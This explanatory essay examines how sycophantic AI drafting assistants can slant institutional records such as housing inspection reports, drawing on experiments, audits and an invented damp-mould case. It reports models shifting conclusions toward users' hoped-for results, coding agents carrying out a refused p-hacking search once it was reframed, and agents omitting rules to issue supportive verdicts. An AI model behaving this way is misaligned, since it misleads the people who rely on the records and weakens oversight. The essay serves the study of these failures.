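# How agreeable AI assistants could slowly corrupt institutional records and decisions

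## The claim, its terms and an example

Many organisations now use AI assistants to write the first draft of reports, case notes, summaries and database entries. An assistant here means a system built on a large language model that drafts, summarises or edits text for a user. Researchers have found that the output of these systems tends to shift towards what the user already seems to believe, which they call sycophancy. Most writing on the subject concerns the effect on the user, who may become more confident than the evidence warrants. But people also file these drafts, which puts the bias into the official record, where software and colleagues who never saw the conversation use the text as evidence.

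### What makes a document a record

ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard for records management, defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset" in the course of business or under a legal obligation. An institutional record is, more narrowly, a document or database entry that an organisation keeps and later relies on as evidence of what happened or what someone found. Under the standard, a record is reliable if people can trust it as a full and accurate account of the facts and can depend on it in later work. People with direct knowledge of the facts should create the record at the time or soon afterwards. The standard also allows "systems routinely used to conduct the transaction" to create records. The drafters presumably had tills and booking systems in mind.

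Courts have had to explain why people should believe a record more readily than a conversation. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what it asserts, but they make an exception for records of a regularly conducted activity. The committee notes to that rule, reproduced by govinfo (2013), attribute the unusual reliability of business records to systematic checking, the habits of precision that regular record-keeping creates, businesses' experience of relying on their own records, and the employee's duty to be accurate. English civil courts can also accept a document from a public authority's records without further proof.

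The same American notes describe a limit to this assurance. A police officer who writes a report has a duty to be accurate, but a bystander who tells the officer what happened does not, so recording the bystander's story carefully doesn't make it more likely to be true. An assistant is like the bystander in that it has no duty of accuracy, and it also has no direct knowledge of the building or the patient. The author, meaning the person who asks for the draft and files it under their own name, has both. How far the author's signature makes up for what the assistant lacks depends on how closely the author reads the draft.

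The American rule covers opinions and diagnoses as well as acts and events. Traditional business records hardly ever contained opinions, according to the notes. Many modern records do, and a diagnosis leaves much more room for an assumption than a delivery date does.

### How an assistant drafts a report

A large language model is a program that extends a text piece by piece, computing how likely each possible continuation is. When someone asks an assistant for a report, the software combines the organisation's standing instructions, the notes, transcript or table of readings, and whatever the author typed in the chat into one long input, and the model generates the report from all of it. A moisture reading and the remark that the tenant never opens a window both reach the model as text, and either can affect the report's wording unless the instructions distinguish between them.

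The same step can fill in a database. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a handbook for researchers who label texts with these models, describes how. The user defines a field and its permitted values, and the software forces the model's answer into that form. In the handbook's running example, the model reads a student's conversation about study plans and rates how specific the student's goal is, from 0 to 2. The model writes several paragraphs of points for and against when asked for free text, but when asked for a structured answer it returns a 1, which later calculations use, and a short justification in an optional second field.

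The running example is an invented housing authority. Its inspectors visit homes where tenants have reported damp, and most of them assume that tenants cause it by drying washing indoors, keeping the windows shut and heating too little. One inspector visits a ground-floor flat and notes mould on the bedroom's outside wall, a high moisture reading low down on that wall, an overflowing gutter above it, and a clothes horse in the bedroom. She gives these notes to an AI assistant in a chat, adds that this is another condensation case, and asks for the usual write-up. The draft opens with the clothes horse, continues with a paragraph of advice about ventilation, and mentions the gutter in a last line on general upkeep. The assistant enters "condensation, occupant behaviour" in a field headed "cause of damp". The inspector signs the report. Her team leader is the reviewer in this example, because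 he approves the report without having taken part in the chat. He finds it clear and complete.

The entry is then used outside the file. A yearly summary for the authority's board counts the causes of damp across all inspections, and the repairs budget is based on that summary. A statistical model that ranks homes for repair also uses past entries to estimate which buildings need work. None of these uses the line about the gutter.

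The authority in this example is invented, but real landlords have made the same assumption. England's Housing Ombudsman, in *Spotlight on: Damp and mould* (2021), criticised landlords for initially assuming that the cause was condensation due to the resident's "lifestyle". The investigation covered 410 complaints about 142 landlords and found maladministration in 56% of cases, according to the Housing Ombudsman's announcement (2021). In one case, a specialist contractor had recommended extensive works on the home of a tenant, Ms J. Five months after that inspection, the landlord sent its own staff, whose report attributed "severe damp/mould" to "lifestyle and the amount of residents living in the property". The landlord scheduled a mould wash and anti-mould paint. Environmental health officers later issued an Improvement Notice, and the landlord then told Ms J that the works were so extensive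 that she would have to move out. The staff report was one-sided rather than simply false, since Ms J herself argued that overcrowding had contributed. No AI was involved in writing it, so the fair comparison for an AI-drafted report is the report the same inspector would have written alone, not a perfect one.

### Random mistakes, hallucination and slant

An inspection report can be wrong because someone picked the wrong item from a menu. Such mistakes are random, meaning that each has its own cause and they have no consistent direction. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building systems that extract information from text, contrasts them with systematic errors, which share a cause, so one fix can remove many at once. It treats hallucinations as a third category.

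Hallucination is invented content in a model's output, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes as plausible falsehoods. A summary is usually checked against its source document. In a made-up example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a company misses analysts' expectations in a news article but exceeds them in the summary. In the housing authority, a hallucination might be a humidity reading that nobody took, which could implicate the tenant, the wall or neither.

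A draft has slant when it departs from what its sources support, toward what its author assumed. It can do this without containing a false sentence. Everything in the report on the flat could be true, including the details about the clothes horse and the gutter, and the report would still mislead through its order, its emphasis and the one value in the "cause" field. A checker that compared each sentence of the narrative with the inspector's notes would find nothing to flag.

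*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which true examples misled people. The researchers asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Everyone started from 2-4-6, stated a guess, and received further examples from a chatbot. For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to pick examples that followed the real rule and also fitted the person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. In that group, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of the people who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guess. Batista and Griffiths also argue mathematically that even a fully rational reader would be misled in the same way if they assumed the examples were a fair sample. Although a number game is very different from a building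 inspection, a board member who reads a summary of inspection reports is in much the same position.

These categories can overlap. If the author of the company summary had been hoping for good news, the invented sentence would be both a hallucination and a slant. Sycophancy refers to a cause, namely a change in a model's output that comes from what the user seems to believe or want rather than from evidence. Slant is a property of the document, whatever its cause, which is why the report on Ms J's home could have one.

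The research literature uses the term more loosely. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, count five ways of measuring sycophancy. One gives the model a description of the user, and another asks it "Are you sure?". They point out that some of these methods cannot distinguish sycophancy from personalisation or from a general lack of robustness. To measure sycophancy under the narrower definition, a test has to hold the evidence fixed, change only what the user appears to believe, and check whether the output changes.

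### Why a lean does not cancel

Suppose the housing authority files 2,000 reports in a year, and that living habits really are the main cause of damp in 800 of them. Suppose also that 200 reports name the wrong cause. If the mistakes are random and strike one report in ten whatever the true cause, 80 of the tenant cases go down as building faults and 120 of the building faults go down as tenant cases. The board reads a total of 840, which is 42% instead of 40%. If all 200 mistakes run from building to tenant, the board reads 1,000, or 50%. The number of wrong reports is the same. (The random mistakes do not cancel exactly, because there are more building faults to get wrong.)

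For a quantity that varies by degree, the error in each record can be written as *b* + *u*, where *b* is a lean common to all the records and *u* is a random part that averages zero. When *n* independent records are averaged, the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 2,000 records, it falls to about a forty-fifth of its size in a single record. The lean *b* does not shrink, so collecting more records makes the average look more certain without correcting the error they share.

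The annotation handbook gives a small real example of scores that lean one way. On ten student conversations, the model scored higher than the human expert seven times, the same three times and never lower. The model's average was 1.7, and the experts' was 1.0. The handbook traces the lean to instructions that defined "specific" too loosely, and better instructions eventually brought close agreement with the experts. Nobody's wishes played a part in this lean, so a lean in the output doesn't by itself prove sycophancy.

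The authority's ranking model looks for a relationship between the kind of building and the need for repair, which is a more delicate use of the records than adding them up, because the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient notes from a drug study in which the drug's true effect on a side effect was 1.0. When an automated reader mislabelled 15% of the notes at random, the estimated effect was 0.62. A reader that was right 93.6% of the time, but missed the side effect mainly in patients who had taken the drug, gave an estimate of 0.37. A reader with the opposite bias and 93.8% accuracy gave 1.43. Random errors pulled the estimate well towards zero, but the biased readers distorted it more with fewer than half as many mistakes. If inspectors blame condensation more readily in some blocks than in others, the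 model's rankings will reflect that habit as well as the condition of the walls.

There is some evidence that the text around an item produces patterned errors like these. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a paper on labelling business texts, found that context and cues of prestige shifted language models' labels too systematically to be random noise. According to the paper, such errors can exaggerate or even reverse later results.

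### The claim as five premises

The worry about institutional records is an argument in five steps.

1. Assistants move drafts towards the author's assumption. The inspector mentions condensation, and the report comes out more about condensation than her notes warrant.
2. Authors and reviewers do not remove the shift. She signs and her team leader approves.
3. Across an organisation the shifts point the same way. Her colleagues make the same assumption about other flats.
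4. People and systems reuse records, so one error produces others. The entry reaches the board summary, the budget and the ranking model, and perhaps the next inspector's assistant as background on the flat.
5. Ordinary checks do not catch this in time, which in the example means before the board has settled the budget.

On the first premise, Brookings, the Washington research institute, published an account of experiments in which models answered factual questions less accurately when users supplied wrong suggestions. The account also warned of a feedback loop between agreeable systems and human judgment. On the second premise, TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, an article for business executives, calls human oversight inadequate when the person overseeing the AI framed the request and already knows the answer they want. The article also mentions contrary evidence from a Carnegie Mellon University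 working paper, in which the AI was measurably sycophantic but people who used it still moved away from their starting positions on average. Likewise, an assistant might include the gutter in a report when a hurried inspector would have left it out.

The third premise matters more than it may seem to, because a shared assumption is what makes individual bad reports add up to a wrong picture of the housing stock. If half the inspectors blamed tenants and the other half blamed roofs, an assistant that agreed with everybody would still spoil many reports, with consequences for the people living in those homes, but the board's total might come out roughly right. The shared assumption can come from training, office habit or a common way of phrasing requests, and it can exist before anyone installs an assistant.

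The first three premises are enough to give the board a distorted summary. The other two concern whether the distortion spreads and lasts, which depends on the correction rate, the share of wrong entries that an organisation finds and repairs in a given period. An authority that reopened most doubtful cases within weeks could tolerate considerable slant, but if it learned of its errors only through complaints, it would already have spent the money. Each premise can also hold partially. For example, a reviewer who catches half the slanted reports leaves the other half in the file. No study has yet followed a slant through all five steps inside one institution, so the evidence for each step has to come from separate experiments and field studies, on different tasks and often with different models.

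## How a user's assumption gets into an AI-drafted document

The inspector told the assistant that the flat was another condensation case. To find out whether her remark changed the report, someone would have to run the job twice, once with her notes and the remark and once with the notes alone. If the draft with the remark leans further towards condensation than the notes justify, and the other draft does not, the remark caused the lean. Measuring sycophancy means measuring this difference between two outputs. (Auditors can run the same comparison on a working system.)

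Language models pick their words partly at random, so even two drafts from identical notes will differ. Experimenters therefore produce each version many times and compare averages. Changing only the user's view is hard, because a remark about condensation also puts the word "condensation" into the input. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect with a sentence that named an answer without supporting it ("One of the listed options is B"). On multiple-choice questions, the bare mention moved the models at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B. Some apparent deference is therefore caused by the word's presence in the input, although it would mislead a reader of the housing file just as much.

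### Why agreement alone proves little

The report on the flat could match the inspector's opinion because she is right. The model might also have named condensation as the cause whatever she said, perhaps because its training text contains so much advice about opening windows. In that case the report would be slanted, but not because of her remark, so asking inspectors to keep their opinions out of the chat wouldn't help.

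*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Its automated grader labels each claim as, for example, valid, refuted, contested or impossible to verify, then places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Attacking a true claim counts as a different mistake.

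*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic when three conditions hold. The user gives some cue about what they believe or want, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response a worse account of the evidence, for example by hiding uncertainty or leaving out relevant alternatives. A response can meet these conditions without containing an error, so they can apply to the housing report even if every sentence in it is true.

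The last condition is there because a user's view can be evidence. The inspector had been in the flat, which the model had not. If she had written that the wall was wet only where the washing hung, the report ought to change. Even her opinion alone is some evidence if she has seen hundreds of damp bedrooms, so the draft might reasonably shift a little towards condensation. But nothing in her remark suggests that the gutter matters less than it did in her notes, so a draft that moves it to the last line goes beyond what she said. People will disagree about how large a shift is reasonable. Most experiments avoid this problem by using questions with a known answer.

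Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for behaviour that has little to do with reports. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that they have applied it to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism. A finding that a chatbot flatters people about their poems, or makes them surer of themselves, is weak evidence about how it would fill in the field for the cause of damp in a report.

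### Where the tendency comes from

To build an assistant, developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text, then train it further on example conversations and on judgments about which of two answers is better. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so a model trained on their judgments learns to agree with them. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues showed this preference in people and found sycophancy in five assistants.

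The preference for agreeable answers is weaker and less consistent than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three large collections of human judgments. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was fine. For mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection, where members of the public voted on an open website, and slightly negative in another, whose annotators came from five countries. What a model learns about agreeing seems to depend a good deal on whose judgments its developers use.

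Developers also use other language models as judges. The same researchers had a model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for that. A small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses after training on schemes that emphasised such values, compared with 36.9% after training on schemes that rewarded the opposite. The researchers had picked the twenty values because they expected them to cause problems, so the result shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of its usual size. They also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reported that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

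Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the released assistant, to find which training stage adds the behaviour. They found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in its input, and more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger with a poor record. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") was common in all the further-trained models, but largely absent from the base models that they could test in conversation. The inspector put a claim in the input and never argued with the assistant, so the first behaviour is the one that matters for her report, and it is present before any training to please users.

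Their measurements also show why counting how often an answer changes can mislead. Suppose a model, reading only the inspector's notes, gives a building fault a probability of 0.6 and condensation 0.3, so the odds favour the fault 2 to 1. Yao and colleagues call the logarithm of these odds the "gap", which is about 0.69 here, and call the amount by which a suggestion reduces it the "push". If the suggestion divides the odds by 2.5, a push of about 0.92, they fall to 0.8 to 1 and the entry changes to condensation. If the model had started at 0.95 against 0.02, the same push would have left the odds at 19 to 1 and the entry unchanged.

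In the model families tested, further training made the gap between the model's top two answers two to twenty times larger. The assistants therefore changed their answers less often than the base models, even though they gave the user's claim no less weight. The main tests used small open models and looked only at a single-letter answer, so they do not show what happens when a model writes a page of prose. But they suggest that a user's remark is most likely to change the answer in doubtful cases, such as a flat with both a clothes horse and a leaking gutter.

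A supplier can also make an assistant more agreeable by accident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release. An organisation that drafted its reports with that model would have received more agreeable drafts for several days without changing anything itself, and the reports would have remained in its records after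 the update was withdrawn.

### What it looks like in a report

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also list the ways inappropriate agreement appears in a response. Outright agreement is the obvious one, but a model can also drop a correct position under pressure or hedge a correct claim to avoid offending people who are absent. Four other forms fit a written report well. The model can leave out a relevant concern (omission) or adopt the user's confidence instead of the confidence the evidence supports (certainty matching). It can also steer towards the user's view through hedged or apparently balanced language (implicit agreement), or leave the judgment to the user when the evidence calls for a challenge (unwarranted deference).

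Their scheme covers a model's own statements and excludes text it writes on a user's behalf, so applying it to an inspection report goes beyond its scope. This seems fair because the housing authority will treat the draft as a finding, not as the inspector's personal plea. The table shows how each form could change one sentence of her report.

| Form | A sentence that the notes support | The sentence after the shift |
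|---|---|---|
| Omission | The gutter above the affected wall was overflowing, and a clothes horse stood in the bedroom. | A clothes horse stood in the bedroom. |
| Certainty matching | Condensation is one possible cause of the mould. | Condensation is the cause of the mould. |
| Implicit agreement | The moisture reading was high near the bottom of the outside wall, below an overflowing gutter. | Damp can have many causes, but drying washing indoors adds a lot of moisture to a room. |
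| Unwarranted deference | The inspector suspects condensation, but nobody has ruled out the gutter. | The inspector has identified this as a condensation case, and no further investigation is necessary. |

Only the sentence about certainty makes a claim about the mould that a checker could find unsupported by the notes. The sentences about the clothes horse and washing are true. The last sentence may be the most damaging, because it presents a passing remark in a chat as a qualified officer's identification. A reader of the file can't tell that she typed the remark before the assistant had looked at anything.

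The wording of the remark matters too. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 open models and added a right or wrong opinion in 21 phrasings. The phrasing with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unnamed expert's opinion had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 0.16. Claims about the user's own expertise or power over the model made little difference. Part of the effect of "we" may be an artefact, since a model that is asked what "we" think could reasonably repeat what "we" have just said. Still, people in offices do write that way, and an inspector who types "we're treating this as condensation" has used something close to the most effective phrasing in the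 experiment.

### Experiments in which models report on data

Writing a report is very different from answering factual questions because the model has to select evidence, weigh it and word a conclusion. The experiments closest to report writing gave models data and asked for a written finding.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in price rises of 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and no rise in three other departments, so they knew the true average rise by the end was about 4.2%. They also added seasonal patterns, missing entries and random shocks, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the wrong answer. A competent but basic analysis gives about 2%, because it averages in the months before the rises had taken full effect.

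Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models the data, the means to run code on it, and one of three requests. The neutral one began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and the third asked the model to show that they did not. The three requests concerned the same data and question, and differed only in the result the user hoped for. Allen and Peterson ran most combinations 30 times, then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

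The models that did best on the neutral request tended to give higher estimates when the user hoped for a rise and estimates closer to zero when the user hoped for no rise. The downward shift was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were then the newest and most capable models from their four suppliers. Allen and Peterson measure this shift as the fraction of the neutral estimate that disappears. A model that reports 2% when the request is neutral and 0.5% when the user wants no effect scores 0.75, and a model whose estimate doesn't change scores 0. On this measure, the models that were most accurate on the neutral request often shifted the most.

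The measure divides by the neutral estimate, which should be close to zero in the three departments where prices did not rise, so small shifts there can produce large values. A second score, which gave points for sound methods and correct conclusions, showed the same pattern without that division, but a model that starts with few points can lose only a few. The trade-off between accuracy and stability is therefore less certain than the shift itself.

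In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, however, larger models adopted wrong opinions less often than smaller ones. The two results may be compatible. A short factual question has one answer, and a model that has learned it has a basis for rejecting a wrong opinion. A hospital dataset allows many defensible analyses, and Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more of them and is better at predicting which the user would welcome. If that is right, a better model would help with the facts in an inspection report but might not help with the report's judgment of the cause.

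Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model could present its findings kindly, or suggest further analyses, without changing the estimate. This is their reply to the objection that "I want to show" is simply an instruction to argue one side. In the housing report, the equivalent of the estimate is the entry in the "cause of damp" field. An inspector may fairly ask for a brief or tactful report, but how she asks should not change that entry.

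Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave one unnamed model a fixed summary of statistical results and asked what the results showed. They worded the request in four ways: neutral, strictly honest, eager for any sign of significance, and brutally critical. They also used four versions of the summary. The first described a real effect. The second described an apparent effect that was explained by the length of the texts under study. The third described a well-founded finding of no effect, from 120 observations. The fourth showed no clear effect but had only 24 observations, so the right conclusion was that nobody could tell whether there was one. They ran each combination 30 times, which produced 480 reports.

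A second language model compared each report with the correct interpretation and marked separately whether the factual conclusion and the tone had shifted. Each box in the table shows the percentage of reports with a shifted conclusion, then the percentage with a shifted tone.

| What the data held | Neutral | Strictly honest | Eager for significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
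| An effect with another explanation | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| A well-founded null result | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| Too little data to tell | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

Eager requests changed the tone of 90% of the reports on the well-founded null result but did not change the conclusion of any. The significance column shows 100% in the bottom row, mostly because of reports that described the result as a clean or credible null when the data could not settle the matter. These reports noted the small sample and did not claim the effect the user had hoped for, so their error was overconfidence rather than flattery.

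Harsh requests distorted the facts more. When the user asked for brutal criticism of a real effect, 97% of the reports cast doubt on it, citing the sample size or the suspicious regularity of the results. The same request led to a wrong conclusion in 70% of the reports on the small sample. Balani and Panda don't mention this figure when they say that the trouble is concentrated in two combinations. It is debatable whether this is sycophancy, since the user had told the model to look only for weaknesses, but it is clearly a danger to records. A landlord's officer who asks an assistant to scrutinize whether a tenant's complaint is valid has made a harsh request, and may get a report that doubts a real leak.

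In the row for the effect with another explanation, none of the 120 reports reached a wrong conclusion, whatever the request. The summary behind these reports contained an explicit warning, for every group of results, that the effect had not survived a check. This warning seems to have kept the conclusions correct, though the tone still turned hostile in 83% of the harsh cases. These figures come from one model and one fixed summary for each kind of data, so a different summary might give different numbers. The tone mark was also meant for reports whose conclusion was still correct, but in two combinations the judging model gave nearly every report both the tone mark and the wrong-conclusion mark.

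Asher and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which write and run programs largely on their own. According to Balani and Panda's summary of the study, the agents reanalysed four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. They refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. But when the researchers described the same search through alternative analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out and produced inflated results, more so where the original study's design left more room for choice. Whether the agents refused evidently depended on how improper the request sounded, and an inspector who mentions condensation in passing has not asked for anything improper.

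*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post on the same kind of tool, describes two further studies second-hand. In one, a prompt that invited confirmation raised Codex's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.1% on studies whose results reproduced, but lowered its detection rate from 90% to 60% on studies whose results did not. Anyone who tested only cases where the author is right would mistake this bias for an improvement. In the other study, a similar prompt raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same. The verdicts changed because the agent left out some of the rules for reaching them, and if the figures hold up, it did so on a large scale.

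Filling in a database field is closer to labelling than to analysis. Balani and Panda report that Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, and found that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt could change the labels enough to reverse a study's statistical conclusion. This could happen even when the prompt didn't include anyone's beliefs. Some differences between inspectors' entries will therefore come from harmless habits in how they phrase prompts, and a test for sycophancy has to separate these from the effect of a stated view.

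The kind of document requested also matters. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models workplace correlations that could not establish causation. Depending on the model, between 91.7% and 100% of responses avoided a causal claim when the request was for academic scrutiny, but only 6.7% to 18.3% did when it was for practical advice. The study varied the type of request rather than the user's belief, so this isn't sycophancy in the sense of the two-output comparison. It is still relevant here, because "cause of damp" is a causal claim and "the usual write-up" is a practical request. A one-sentence reminder about causal relationships restored the caution in most responses, so the models were able to apply it, but without the reminder they usually left it out of practical writing, which is the kind organisations keep.

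Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this does not always expose a weak assumption. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six older models with and without such reasoning. When a model had originally been right and the user then suggested a wrong answer, reasoning cut the rate of giving in from 38% to 8% in one model and from 32% to 24% in another, but raised it from 8% to 17% in Claude 3.5. On questions without a single right answer, models that ended up agreeing with the user sometimes gave one-sided arguments that ignored the drawbacks of the user's view. A reviewer who received such reasoning with the housing report would see an orderly case for condensation and might trust the report more because of it.

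### Two objections

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to calling language models sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage and a model has no interests to advance. They prefer to call models complacent, meaning that training leaves them with a tendency to go along with the user's input without questioning it. They think developers can still be sycophantic towards their customers.

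This is a reasonable point about language, but it doesn't weaken the first premise, because comparing two outputs assumes no motive. Germani and Spitale propose to measure complacency partly by a model's sensitivity to the user's framing and the stability of its output when the prompt changes slightly, which is much the same test. Their description also fits some results better than flattery does, such as the reports that argued against a real effect because the request was for harsh criticism. But if a model goes along with its input in general, it should also go along with a surveyor's report or a gas engineer's certificate, and the author's view would be only one influence among several.

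*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests that models adopt a user's wrong claim because they give it too much weight as information, and that trying to please an audience has little to do with it. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. A claim from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool changed the models' answers far more often than the same claim from the user. When the user and a reliable-looking source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually followed the source. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference.

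This is partly good news for an organisation, because a draft that rests on a surveyor's report should follow the surveyor even if the author disagrees. However, the experiment did not test drafting, and it left out the cases in which the model kept its original answer. The ranking of sources isn't fixed either. In the small open models that Yao and colleagues tested, a user who insisted on an answer influenced the model more than a professor who only stated one.

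Making a model less responsive to its user can also make it less responsive to reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of these questions. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found a thousand internal weights, out of billions, that supported deference to the user. Setting those weights to zero also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A housing authority that chose an assistant only because it resisted inspectors' opinions might find that it also resisted a surveyor's corrections.

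Several ordinary situations lack the protection that a good source offers. The most common is probably the one in the example, where the input contains no competing claim. The inspector's notes record a moisture reading and an overflowing gutter, but not what caused the mould. The only statement about the cause is her own. In the experiment, by contrast, each source named an answer, so the model could compare one stated conclusion with another.

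A user can also tell the model what a source says without showing it the source. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user reported what a lookup tool had returned, most models shifted their answers nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. If an inspector writes "the contractor says it's condensation" without attaching the contractor's report, the model gives her statement much of the weight it would give the report, even if she has misremembered what he said. If the source is an earlier inspection record that contains the same assumption, the model's trust in sources strengthens its bias toward that assumption instead of correcting it.

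Finally, even when a source keeps a model's conclusion accurate, the emphasis can still be wrong. The model could copy the surveyor's finding faithfully but open with the clothes horse, and a multiple-choice test would not detect this.

The case of Ms J shows how much a draft can depend on which documents the assistant is given. An assistant given the specialist contractor's report might well have kept its recommendation of extensive works, whatever the landlord's staff believed. If the assistant had been given only the notes from the staff's own visit, it would have had nothing from the contractor that contradicted their view.

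## What audits and field studies of AI-drafted records have found

The experiments described so far ended when the model finished writing. Social workers, doctors and police officers already file AI-drafted records, and auditors and researchers have begun to examine them. They have found invented symptoms, wrong drugs and missing facts, and some of these errors had reached official files. But none of them compared drafts produced with and without the author's opinion. Their work supports part of the second premise, that people file drafts without fully correcting them, but the first premise remains untested outside the laboratory.

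In all three professions the usual tool is a scribe, software that records and transcribes a conversation, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note, letter or report. Unlike the housing inspector's assistant, which had only her notes and her remark, a scribe also has what the patient or client said, so its draft is less likely to rest on the author's claim alone.

The author's view can still get into an AI-drafted record. A doctor who says "this sounds like stress" during a consultation has put a diagnosis into the transcript. Draft One, a police tool from the American body-camera maker Axon, takes in the officer's view more directly. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the officer enters basic details, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest, and the model writes a narrative from these entries and the camera's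 audio. An officer who enters a scuffle as an assault does roughly what the inspector did when she called the flat another condensation case.

### Social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, carried out 39 interviews in England and Scotland about scribes in social care. Most were with social workers who used the tools, and the others were with council managers and with specialists who develop or evaluate the technology. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings at a webinar whose transcript appears in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The study covered 17 local authorities. Its subject is much larger than that, since one product alone was in use in 85 authorities in 2025, according to the institute's Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*

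*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, describes a social worker who found a mention of suicidal ideation in an AI draft, although the client had never spoken of it. The social worker deleted the passage before it reached the case file. The article also quotes an interviewee who had seen errors remain in a child's file, such as wrong names or a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly.

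The suicidal ideation was a hallucination, and there is no sign that it matched anything the social worker believed. The wrong names look like random mistakes. A third kind of error resembles the one in the damp report. Bruff described drafts that dwelt on the weather or a pet when the social worker wanted the record to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. As with the clothes horse and the gutter, true details took the place of the important one. But these drafts had not shifted towards what the social worker wanted, so a model can evidently get the emphasis wrong without any encouragement from its user.

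The social workers checked their drafts in very different ways. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time, and Parker mentions people who spent hours. No interviewee reported missing an AI error in their own work, but several had seen such errors in colleagues' work. People can only report the errors they notice, so the interviews show that errors reach care files but can't show how often. Most councils didn't know either, because their evaluations focused on time saved.

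Someone who was in the room has a fair chance of catching an invented symptom on a quick read. Parker suggests that a small but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot. If a scribe described women's needs a little more mildly than men's, each summary might look fine to the social worker who signed it, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many summaries. Such a bias would distort a council's totals even if none of its staff shared it.

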